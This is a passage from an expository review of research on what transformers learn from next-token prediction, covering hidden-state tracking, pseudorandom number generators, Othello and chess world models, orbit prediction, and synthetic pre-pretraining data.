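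The model's output is then an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers in each setting (α, γ and a power β applied to the complexities). The fitted formula closely matched the transformers' outputs, with a mean R² of 0.97 for the weighted sums and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also correctly predicted that the switch to memorising comes disproportionately later as the number of urns grows.

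In their view, whether such learning is Bayesian depends on what one assumes. The generalising predictor is ideal for the larger family of urns that the training urns came from, though not for the training urns themselves, and a learner that prefers simple explanations would choose it. "Bayesian" then becomes a looser label, because assuming a suitable preference for simplicity can make it fit behaviour that would otherwise count against it. For that reason, the formula's successful predictions are better evidence than the fact that the label fits.

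The two groups also disagree about what longer training does when there are many sources. Raventós and colleagues report that, above the threshold, more training only brings the model closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in their urn setting, even with a great many sources. Either way, the number of sources and the length of training both affect what a model learns about them. If the same is true of web text, a model might store the habits of authors who appear very often and rely on a general method for everyone else.

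### Sources made of several parts

A passage has a language, a subject, a format and an author. A predictor that tracked every combination of these would need an enormous number of belief states. *Transformers learn factored representations*, from largely the same group as the Mess3 study, tests whether a network tracks such parts separately without explicit information that they exist.

The experiment runs five hidden processes side by side, three Mess3 and two of another kind. Each process produces a symbol at every step, and a fixed code turns each set of five symbols into one of 432 tokens. Nothing about a token's number reveals which symbols it stands for. Each process has three hidden states, so a belief about it varies in two dimensions. Tracking all combinations of states jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

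At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. By the end, it took only 11. Joint tracking would have needed 135 by the same measure. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint tracking, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

*Transformers learn factored representations* also reports that the network represented the processes in nearly separate directions. When the experimenters varied one process and held the other four fixed, the network's activity changed mainly in two dimensions, which overlapped little with the dimensions for the other processes. The separation was already present in the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before its first layer.

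Separate tracking loses nothing in this case because each token gives independent evidence about each process. The experimenters then removed that independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. If the symbols from three processes look very unlikely, the whole token is probably random, so the other two symbols are no evidence about their processes either. A predictor that tracks the processes separately can't use three symbols to discount the other two, so it has a higher loss.

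At every noise level, the networks still dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens, they stayed near 10. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. The early drop suggests that training favours separate parts for some reason beyond the final loss. Recurrent networks also tended to separate the processes, though less cleanly as they got larger.

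Language, subject and format are strongly related in real text. Server logs, for example, are rarely written in verse. The noise experiment therefore resembles web text more closely than the clean one does. It suggests that a model might first estimate such properties separately and learn their connections later, but the five processes were all small and equally important, unlike the properties of web text. The processes also share Mess3's limitation that each belief determines the prediction for the next symbol and vice versa.

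### A hidden state in natural-looking text

Experiments with toy sources can show that next-token training is enough to produce belief states, because the network receives no other training signal. They can't show how often this happens on web text, where the network has thousands of other regularities to learn and tracking a given hidden state may lower the loss only slightly. The theory is also limited, because an account of ideal prediction on the training distribution doesn't predict how a network will treat sequences left out of training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes.

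Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried an intermediate case. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse dictionary. The direction in use was the hidden state. The eight states formed a ring, and at each token the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average. The documents look like ordinary, slightly rambling web text.

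Jerpelea could still calculate the ideal belief, because Gemma gives the probability of each token under each of the eight directions. Even an observer with this belief identified the current state only 76.2% of the time. Each token carries 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, or 1 to 2 nats over a typical stay in one state, but picking one of eight equally likely states takes about 2.1 nats.

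A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the documents alone. Jerpelea trained two more for comparison, one on text that Gemma wrote without any pushing and one on text where the state jumped at random among all eight directions instead of moving round the ring. A linear probe looked for the ideal observer's beliefs in each:

| Training text | R² for the belief | Accuracy on the current state |
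|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| No pushing | Low | Above chance |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Most of the probe's success comes from recognising the traces of the eight directions, which the random-jump model learned almost as well. The 0.08 difference in R² is the evidence that the first model had also learned the ring. This difference disappeared, as it should, when Jerpelea tested only the part of each document before the first change of state. Knowing how states follow one another doesn't help before the state has changed.

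Jerpelea also asked whether the model arranged the eight states themselves in a ring, and nearly concluded, wrongly, that it did. The average activity for each state, plotted in the two dimensions with the most variation, formed a ring in the right order. But just after a change from state 2 to state 3, for example, the model's activity still carries traces of state 2. Since the previous state is always a neighbour, these traces pull each average towards its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring.

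Repeating the analysis on text from before the first change removed the leftovers, and the ring disappeared from the plot. A search of other planes found a ring that accounted for 38% of the variation among the eight averages. Fitting the states in a random order would account for 29% on average, so the ring is faint. Yet the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in both comparison models it ranked near the middle. Jerpelea used one teacher model and one ring, and ran no interventions, so it isn't known whether the small model uses this arrangement.

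### Artificial sources in pretrained models

A model trained on real text may apply what it learned from that text to an artificial source in its prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, such as 533, 460, 689. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so researchers can compare its probabilities for the next number directly with the true curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities nearly matched the curve.

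Inside the model, activity for different averages lay along a smooth curve, and activity for different spreads lay along another. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activity in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700, it left the curve, and halfway along, the model's predictions were much too spread out. When they followed the curve instead, the average changed and the spread stayed about right. These interventions show that the curve matters to the output, but they changed activity in the last layer, where it is already close to a prediction.

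Sarfati and colleagues also changed the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. A Bayesian observer that assumes a single, unchanging curve would keep averaging all the numbers, so after 100 numbers from the new source it would still expect about 336. Llama moved to the new average far sooner. Its predictions spread out for about 300 tokens and then narrowed again, and when the source kept switching back and forth, it adjusted faster each time. Llama therefore doesn't behave like an observer that assumes a fixed source, but it may still behave like one that expects sources to switch, which is a more suitable assumption for text that joins unrelated documents.

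A harder test is whether a model keeps track of how much evidence it has. Suppose one coin has given 6 heads in 8 flips and another 48 in 64. The formula for evenly spread biases gives heads a probability of 0.70 for the first and 0.74 for the second. After four more tails, the first estimate should drop to 0.50, but the second only to 0.70. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that language models miss this difference when they read a summary of the evidence. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters treated a summary as worth a few dozen written-out observations, whether it described 8 or 64, and the largest models tested were no closer to the correct weight. This suggests that the models don't store how much evidence is behind an answer, and instead work it out again from the text each time.

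Dai and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 artificial sources with four hidden states each. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal as the prompt grew longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, but no single known method matched them for every source and prompt length. In some cases the predictions fitted a simple weighting of recent tokens, in others a weighting of token combinations, and in others a method that estimates how the hidden state changes. Dai and colleagues ruled out only the standard procedure for estimating the source's parameters explicitly. They also found layers from which a probe could read the quantities used by one of these methods, although the later layers did not use them.

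## Models trained on number generators, game records and planetary orbits

Hidden Markov sources are random by design, so even an ideal predictor can only give probabilities. Other sources follow exact rules. A number generator computes each number from the one before, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and gravity determines where a planet goes next. When a network predicts such a source well, researchers can check whether it has learned the source's rule or found another method that gives the same answers.

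### A small generator worked by hand

Programs that need random-looking numbers usually get them from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces them by arithmetic. One of the oldest kinds is the linear congruential generator:

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m

Here a, c and m are fixed whole numbers, and "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. Suppose that m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, and that the first number is 1. The second is 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. For the third, 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. The sequence runs

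1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once per cycle, so counting which numbers are common doesn't help a predictor. The binary digits are much more regular:

| Binary digit | Value in the 16 numbers above | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 steps |
| Twos | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 4 steps |
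| Fours | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 8 steps |
| Eights | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 16 steps |

The same pattern holds for any generator of this kind that visits all m numbers, if m is a power of two. A predictor can use the pattern without working out a or c. To predict the ninth number, it can look back eight places to the first, which is 0001 in binary. The last three digits must be 001 again, because each repeats every two, four or eight steps. The eights digit always flips after eight steps, so it becomes 1, which gives 1001, or 9.

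Looking back four places also simplifies the higher digits. Four steps of the generator multiply a number by 5⁴ = 625, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. Each number is therefore 4 more than the number four places earlier, minus 16 if the result is 16 or more.

### How a transformer predicts the generator

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from many such generators and tested them on values of a and c that were not in the training data. With m fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and a single attention head was enough to predict the sequences. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed which numbers were odd or which shared binary digits.

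The network learned to represent the numbers' binary digits during training. Its token vectors varied most along a direction that separated odd numbers from even ones, and the next two directions sorted numbers by their remainder after division by 4. Numbers that shared more of their final binary digits had more similar vectors.

The attention head mostly looked back by the largest power of two that the sequence so far allowed. This explains why accuracy rose in sudden steps, at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At position 8, the network can look back eight places for the first time and copy three digits. It can't look back 16 places until position 16, so accuracy stays roughly level until then.

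To test this account, Tao and colleagues let the head use only the earlier number it attended to most. The network still predicted the lowest digits but could no longer predict the higher ones, which depended on weaker attention to numbers at other distances.

This method needs far more text than an ideal predictor would. When m is known and the generator visits every number, three numbers are enough to find a and c. In the small example, the first two steps are increases of 7 and 3. The multiplier a must turn 7 into 3, so a is 5, because 5 × 7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by m. Then c = 8 − 5 = 3, and every later number can be calculated exactly. The transformers needed a context that grew roughly with the fourth root of m, up to the largest modulus tested, 2³² (about 4.3 billion). They had learned a real property of the generator, but they used it to compare distant numbers.

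### Predicting with an unknown modulus

A harder version of the task changes m from sequence to sequence and tests the network on values of m it did not see in training. The useful digits then depend on m. Binary digits work well for 2,048, which is 2¹¹, but 2,352 is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², so a predictor also needs remainders based on 3 and 7.

Attention heads in the first layer of a four-layer transformer specialised in different prime factors. When Tao and colleagues disabled the head that handled 7, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits for m = 2,352, but it still predicted the base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance.

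Another head attended to the largest numbers so far in the sequence. Every number is smaller than m, so the largest one gives a slightly low estimate of m. Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with the output it produced on a sequence where m = 1,024, and the network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of any other head did not have this effect.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. In one case it was 2,033, and the five lowest binary digits followed their usual cycles, which suggests that m is a multiple of 32. The nearest multiple of 32 is 2,048, the correct value. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network uses its estimate in a similar way to find the right digits, but they could not work out exactly how it computes the higher digits.

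Networks with fewer than three layers did much worse at this task. This may be because a network has to estimate m before it can choose the right digits, and choose the digits before it can copy them. But Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether shallower networks can't carry out the method or don't learn it in training.

### Scrambled generators and random-looking text

Permuted congruential generators, which include the default generator in the NumPy programming library, use arithmetic that is harder to infer from their output. A hidden number advances by the same formula, but the program outputs only a scrambled part of it. In one version, the program combines the two halves of a 16-bit hidden number into 8 bits, then rotates them by an amount that depends on the hidden number's top bits. Many hidden numbers give the same output, so the latest output alone doesn't determine the next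 one.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained one model on unlabeled sequences from several of these generators. Given 512 numbers from a new sequence, its accuracy was above 90% for every variant. Models trained on a single variant were nearly perfect after 128 numbers. When a simpler generator output only one bit of its 16-bit hidden number at each step, a model still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

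The mixed model also learned to distinguish its sources. At the 64th number, activity in the third of its four layers separated only the simplest type of generator from the rest. By the 128th, activity for the different types was clearly separate.

The necessary context grew much faster than for the simple generator. To reach 90% accuracy, a model needed about ½√m numbers, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². For m = 2¹⁶, the hidden number, multiplier and increment together amount to 45 unknown bits, so in principle only six or seven 8-bit outputs could be enough to identify them. If the same law held for NumPy's generator, which has a 128-bit hidden number, a model would need about nine quintillion outputs.

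Training also became harder. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch was still only 4% accurate after 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli overcame this by starting from a model trained on a smaller modulus, and got the best results by also mixing in a few sequences from the smaller generator early in training. They did not test cryptographic generators.

A sequence can therefore pass statistical tests for randomness and still be predictable. Unlike with the hash examples in Yudkowsky's argument, a network can get better at predicting these generators gradually, because each regularity it finds lowers the loss a little. But the successful models were trained on about a million sequences, each with hundreds of consecutive outputs from one small generator. Web text usually contains a single session code or password surrounded by other text. For most such strings, a language model can probably learn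 the length and which characters are used, but not how to predict the next character.

### Reading the Othello board from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves from random games. The network received neither the rules nor the board, yet nearly all its predicted moves were legal. Karvonen (2024) recounts in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that a small neural-network probe could recover the board from the network's activity. When Li and colleagues edited that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

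Linear probes at first failed to recover the Othello board, but Nanda and colleagues found that they worked if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". *From States to Dynamics* (2026) later reported a linear probe that classified the squares in 1,000 new games with 99.4% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models of different designs all learned the board layout.

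*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Critics argued in 2024 that OthelloGPT instead relies on separate rules of thumb.

Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a network doesn't always need to know the whole board to make its next prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to output the full board. The models made mistakes, but their incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

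*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to the training signal. The loss at each position directly strengthens features that help predict the next token there. A network learns the other details of the board because they help with later predictions, or because the parameters that compute them are also useful at other positions.

### Chess pieces and player skill

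Random games reveal nothing about the players. Karvonen instead trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, as plain text, one character at a time. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes could read both the board and something about the players:

| What the probe had to identify | Trained network | Network with random weights |
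|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The players' ratings were not in the text. They are a hidden state of the source that affects which moves are likely, so estimating them lowers the loss. However, the test was fairly easy because it left out the many players rated between 1550 and 2050.

Karvonen then edited the model's internal board in 5,000 positions, removing the piece the model was about to move without changing the text. The share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 41% to 92%. The method sometimes blurred the model's record of other pieces too.

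A second intervention changed the model's estimate of skill. Karvonen subtracted the model's average activity in games between weak players from its average activity in games between strong ones, then added the difference to its activity as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 17% to 43%. From the normal starting position, its win rate rose only from 70% to 72%.

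Random opening moves look like those of bad players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of the games that began with them as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the model was predicting bad players' moves, although it could play better. This resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who makes another person's mistakes when her role requires it.

### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

A chess model can make legal moves 99.8% of the time in typical games and still not have reliably learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tested them against an opponent that played legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies. An ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent. A similar model trained on 16 million human games did so in just under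 40%.

The second model's advantage came partly from staying in familiar positions. When each side first made 30 random moves, the opponent's success rate against it rose to 86%. A model trained on good human games gains little from distinguishing illegal moves from legal but terrible ones, because both are rare in those games.

Balogh and Jelasity also question whether their models use the board that a probe can read. When an opponent tried to confuse the probe, the human-games model made illegal moves, but only 19% of them were legal on the board the probe read. In the other cases, the model's activity contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. Changes that would improve the probe's answer were also almost unrelated to changes that would improve the model's next move.

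The two studies examined different layers, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Karvonen's. Balogh and Jelasity used only the last layer, where a network may have finished using the board and only has to output the next token. Karvonen's probes worked best in earlier layers, where he also intervened on the board. His results are strong evidence that his model uses its internal board. Balogh and Jelasity's results show that having such a board doesn't guarantee legal play.

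### Playing better than the training players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess model could outplay everyone whose games it had learned from. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The first two models reached about 1500, well above the players they had learned from, but the third did not exceed 1500.

The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses moves from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns it. At a temperature near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

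Suppose half the players find the best move in some position and the rest divide evenly among five bad ones. The model plays the best move half the time at temperature 1 and every time near temperature 0. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote, so it helps only when players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake, the model will make it every time at low temperature.

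Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which samples from its exact probabilities can't outperform the best player if all players contribute equally in every position, because its average result is then the average of theirs. The extra skill therefore comes from a choice made after training, though the probabilities contain the information that makes that skill possible.

In the experiments, a few positions accounted for much of the gain, presumably ones where many players blundered in different ways. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because stronger players make less varied moves. They also caution that removing mistakes is different from finding ideas no human could find.

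Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to invented facts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text from 100 simulated experts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made its own errors on the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but was about as accurate as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

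A vote fails when most people share a misconception, but the model can still do well if experts write more about the subjects they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. It follows from the mixture rule, since a question about law makes it more likely that a lawyer wrote the answer. They also describe a third way for a model to do well, which is to combine facts from different experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

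### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, with one token per interval. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out what the model had learned, they developed a test of its inductive bias, the tendencies that determine how a learner generalises from a few examples.

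A simple example of the test uses a marker that moves along a line of five positions. The text records each move as left, right or stay. From position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the pretrained model on a small set of sequences with these labels.
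3. Collect its answers for new sequences.
4. Repeat with many other random labellings.

If the model organises sequences by position, it should give the same answer for sequences that end in the same place. Over many labellings, it should often give different answers for sequences that end in different places. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Transformer | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
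|---|---|---|
| Line, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, no pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Pretraining gave the transformers only a limited tendency to generalise by state, and in Othello it made them treat different boards more alike, especially boards with the same legal moves. Older recurrent networks did better than transformers on the line task.

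For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The pretrained transformer again generalised poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict gravitational force, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law.

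The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A list of positions therefore gives a model little information about the mass. That could explain some of the errors, but a model that had learned Newton's law should still have found how force changes with distance.

The test also measures how easily a model reuses a structure for a new task, which is different from whether it has the structure. The Othello interventions show that a network can use an internal representation of the board to predict moves, but when such a network is trained further on a few examples of a new task, it may rely on something else.

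### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The tokens for neighbouring coordinate intervals start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from the data that the intervals are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86). A network that represents distance this poorly can't calculate a force that depends on it.

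Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to make them more robust. Whether these networks represented ellipses or forces depended on how many earlier positions they could use:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

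A network with only two positions has little choice. For a short time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration comes from gravity. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. This gave better long-range predictions, because noise in a few positions has less effect on a curve fitted to many.

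Liu and colleagues' reply shows that a transformer can represent forces, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu's team simplified the orbits, trained with squared error instead of log loss, and relied on probes. They did not test whether the two-position network could use the forces it represents in a new task.

### When prediction requires the source's rule

It is often harder to predict a source without tracking its current state than without learning its rule. The legal moves in a chess game depend on where the pieces are, so a network that predicts them well in varied games has to keep track of the pieces somehow. But any calculation that gives the right probabilities has the same loss, so a network can predict well without using the source's own rule. For example, the number-generator networks compared distant numbers, and the long-context orbit network fitted a curve.

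The training data determines whether a shortcut is enough for accurate prediction. Some of the number sequences in Tao and colleagues' training data repeated within the available context, so a network could continue them by copying. The transformer learned to copy first and to predict the longer cycles only later. A network trained only on short cycles never learned to handle new moduli, while one trained only on long cycles did, without the usual delay.

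More data helps when it includes cases where the shortcut fails. In Balogh and Jelasity's study, models trained on larger sets of games were consistently harder to trick into illegal moves, although none was fully reliable. For ideal orbits, more examples might not help, because an undisturbed planet stays on its ellipse, so continuing the curve always works.

Researchers could tell the two orbit methods apart by simulating a collision that knocks the planet onto a new path. The two-position network could predict the new orbit correctly once it had two positions from it. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to work better in situations unlike their training data, but they did not run such a test.

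## What changes when the training mix changes

The number-generator networks learned to copy when trained on short cycles and to calculate when trained on long ones, so the training data can change a network's method as well as its accuracy. Researchers study this in language models by training several on different mixtures and comparing their loss, skills and internal parts. Some vary the share of source code or label each document with its source. Others begin training with sequences that no person wrote.

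### Keeping the comparison fair

If the total number of tokens stays fixed, adding one kind of text means removing another. Suppose a mix contains 20% code and 8% mathematics. Removing the code and scaling up everything else raises the share of mathematics to 10%. If the new model is better at mathematics, the reason could be less code or more mathematics. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) limits this problem by giving every model the same ordinary Python code for 70% of its tokens and varying only the other 30%.

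Adding data without removing any causes a different problem, because the model also gets more computation. An additive comparison does not correct for this and tests whether the extra data helps at all. A compute-matched comparison trains the other model on more ordinary text, so that both models use the same amount of computation, and tests whether the new data helps more than ordinary text would.

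The order of the data, the learning-rate schedule and the random starting weights can also affect the result. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the same experiments three times in several languages, training on artificial bracket sequences before real text. Some setups needed less text to reach a given loss in one run and more in another. The smallest English models, with 154 million parameters, gained consistently from most of the artificial languages.

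### Cellular automata before language

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change in steps, each according to its neighbours' current values and a shared rule. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 12 × 12 cells with ten possible values per cell. For each sequence they drew a new rule, a tiny neural network with random, fixed weights. They cut each grid into 36 blocks of four cells and used one token for each of the 10,000 possible blocks. To exclude grids that froze or repeated, they kept only sequences that gzip could not compress to half their size.

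Each sequence therefore has its own source, and there are far too many rules to memorise. To predict the next grid well, a transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

Lee and colleagues trained transformers on 164 million of these tokens, gave them new token vectors and a new output step, and then trained them on ordinary data. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, it was:

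| Main training data | No warm-up | Automata | Brackets | Web text as warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Mathematical pages | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |

Warming up on the automata lowered the average loss on web pages from 3.87 to 3.79 bits per token. Across the main experiments, models with this warm-up reached the final loss of models without it 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, even counting the warm-up tokens. The gain persisted in a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens of text. Gains on reasoning tests were small. For example, with 32 attempts allowed at school mathematics problems, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

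The best automata depended on the text the model trained on next. Models trained next on web text benefited most from the least compressible automaton sequences, while those trained on code benefited most from more regular ones. Code is itself more regular than web or mathematical text. Gzip shrinks it to about 32% of its original size, compared with 60–70% for the other two.

### Sorting, reversing and removing duplicates

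*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used even simpler sequences. For some, a short program generated a random list, then sorted it, reversed it or removed its duplicates, and the model had to predict the result. Others contained nested brackets or the states of a one-dimensional cellular automaton called Rule 110.

Training small transformers on different sequences improved different skills. Bracket sequences raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on retrieving one of 30 stored values, while Rule 110 sequences were best for adding numbers written backwards. The gains disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which kept the token frequencies but destroyed the pattern. Accuracy also fell sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer.

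On larger datasets, a few million of these artificial tokens, about 0.1–0.3% of the total, lowered the loss. With the best sequences, models matched the baseline's loss using 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. For web text, 2.1 million artificial tokens replaced nearly 300 million real ones. A sorted list contains no information about English, so the models must have learned faster from the remaining text.

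### How much depends on the starting weights

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of the automata experiments and found a similar gain, 5.4% lower perplexity. They then reduced the standard deviation of the token vectors' random initial values from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made any difference.

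Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out such an explanation by giving an untrained model weights with the same basic statistics as those of a warmed-up model. The untrained model gained almost nothing, which shows that the exact weights mattered in their setup. But they kept the original scale for the token vectors, so the automata may have helped partly by compensating for a poor initial scale.

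Stern and colleagues also question earlier comparisons with web text as a warm-up. Those studies restarted the learning-rate schedule between the two phases, even when both used text. In Stern and colleagues' tests, restarting the optimizer this way made the final loss worse, so the earlier comparisons may have put the text warm-up at a disadvantage.

When the starting weights were tuned for each method, warming up on automata and brackets still helped models that were then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. In comparisons with equal compute, no artificial warm-up achieved a lower loss on text than training only on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times. A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens didn't benefit either.

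The benefit therefore seems real when text is very scarce, but the large savings at ordinary scales depend on a weak baseline, at least for automata. Stern and colleagues did not test the sorting and duplicate-removal sequences that produced the largest savings in Jiang and colleagues' study.

### Effects that the loss does not show

Two models with the same loss can still differ in what they learn later. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) had a model predict the final contents of a stack after a long series of operations. A stack is a memory from which a program always removes the newest item first, so after "add A, add B, remove, add C", it contains A and C.

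This warm-up was about 1% as long as the text training that followed. The researchers then trained the models briefly on questions that take several steps to answer. On one set of questions, the score for overlap with the correct answer rose by 3.9 points out of 100 in a model with 135 million parameters, although its loss on text was about the same as the baseline's. A model with 360 million parameters also improved on two of the three question sets, despite a slightly worse loss on text.

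Warming up a model on stack sequences, where "remove" takes the newest item, improved its answers to questions where each step needs the previous answer, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. It didn't consistently improve answers to questions that compare two separate facts. When Shinnick and colleagues changed the rule so that "remove" took the oldest item, the model answered multi-step questions worse than it did with no warm-up. Under both rules, the loss on text was similar to the loss without a warm-up. The stack sequences helped most at the start of training and didn't help when they came after the text.

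Stern and colleagues found that models quickly lost much of their ability to predict the warm-up data once text training began, even when that data was code, which uses the same tokens as the later text. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training preserved the ability but did not reliably lower the loss on text. Both studies can be right, because a model may stop predicting stack sequences well and still keep something that helps it learn multi-step questions. But Shinnick and colleagues studied only small models and did not identify what the models kept.

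*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested a bracket warm-up on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points at the three smaller sizes and by 0.6 points at the largest. In one case, a warmed-up model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the baseline scored 62.0 after 84 billion. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference.

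Earlier researchers thought that brackets taught a model something like grammar, because sentences also contain nested parts. In the larger study, grammar scores improved stably in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training mix. In all 12, the models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, which suggests that the warm-up mainly improves retrieval from distant positions. Most of these results come from single runs with one scheme for the starting weights, so Stern and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

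Duplicate-removal sequences were among the most useful in Jiang and colleagues' study, but they lowered the average score by 7.2 points in the larger study's 3-billion-parameter models. This may be because recognising a duplicate requires information only about whether a token has appeared, not where. A result with one artificial source may not hold for another model or training setup.

### The share of source code

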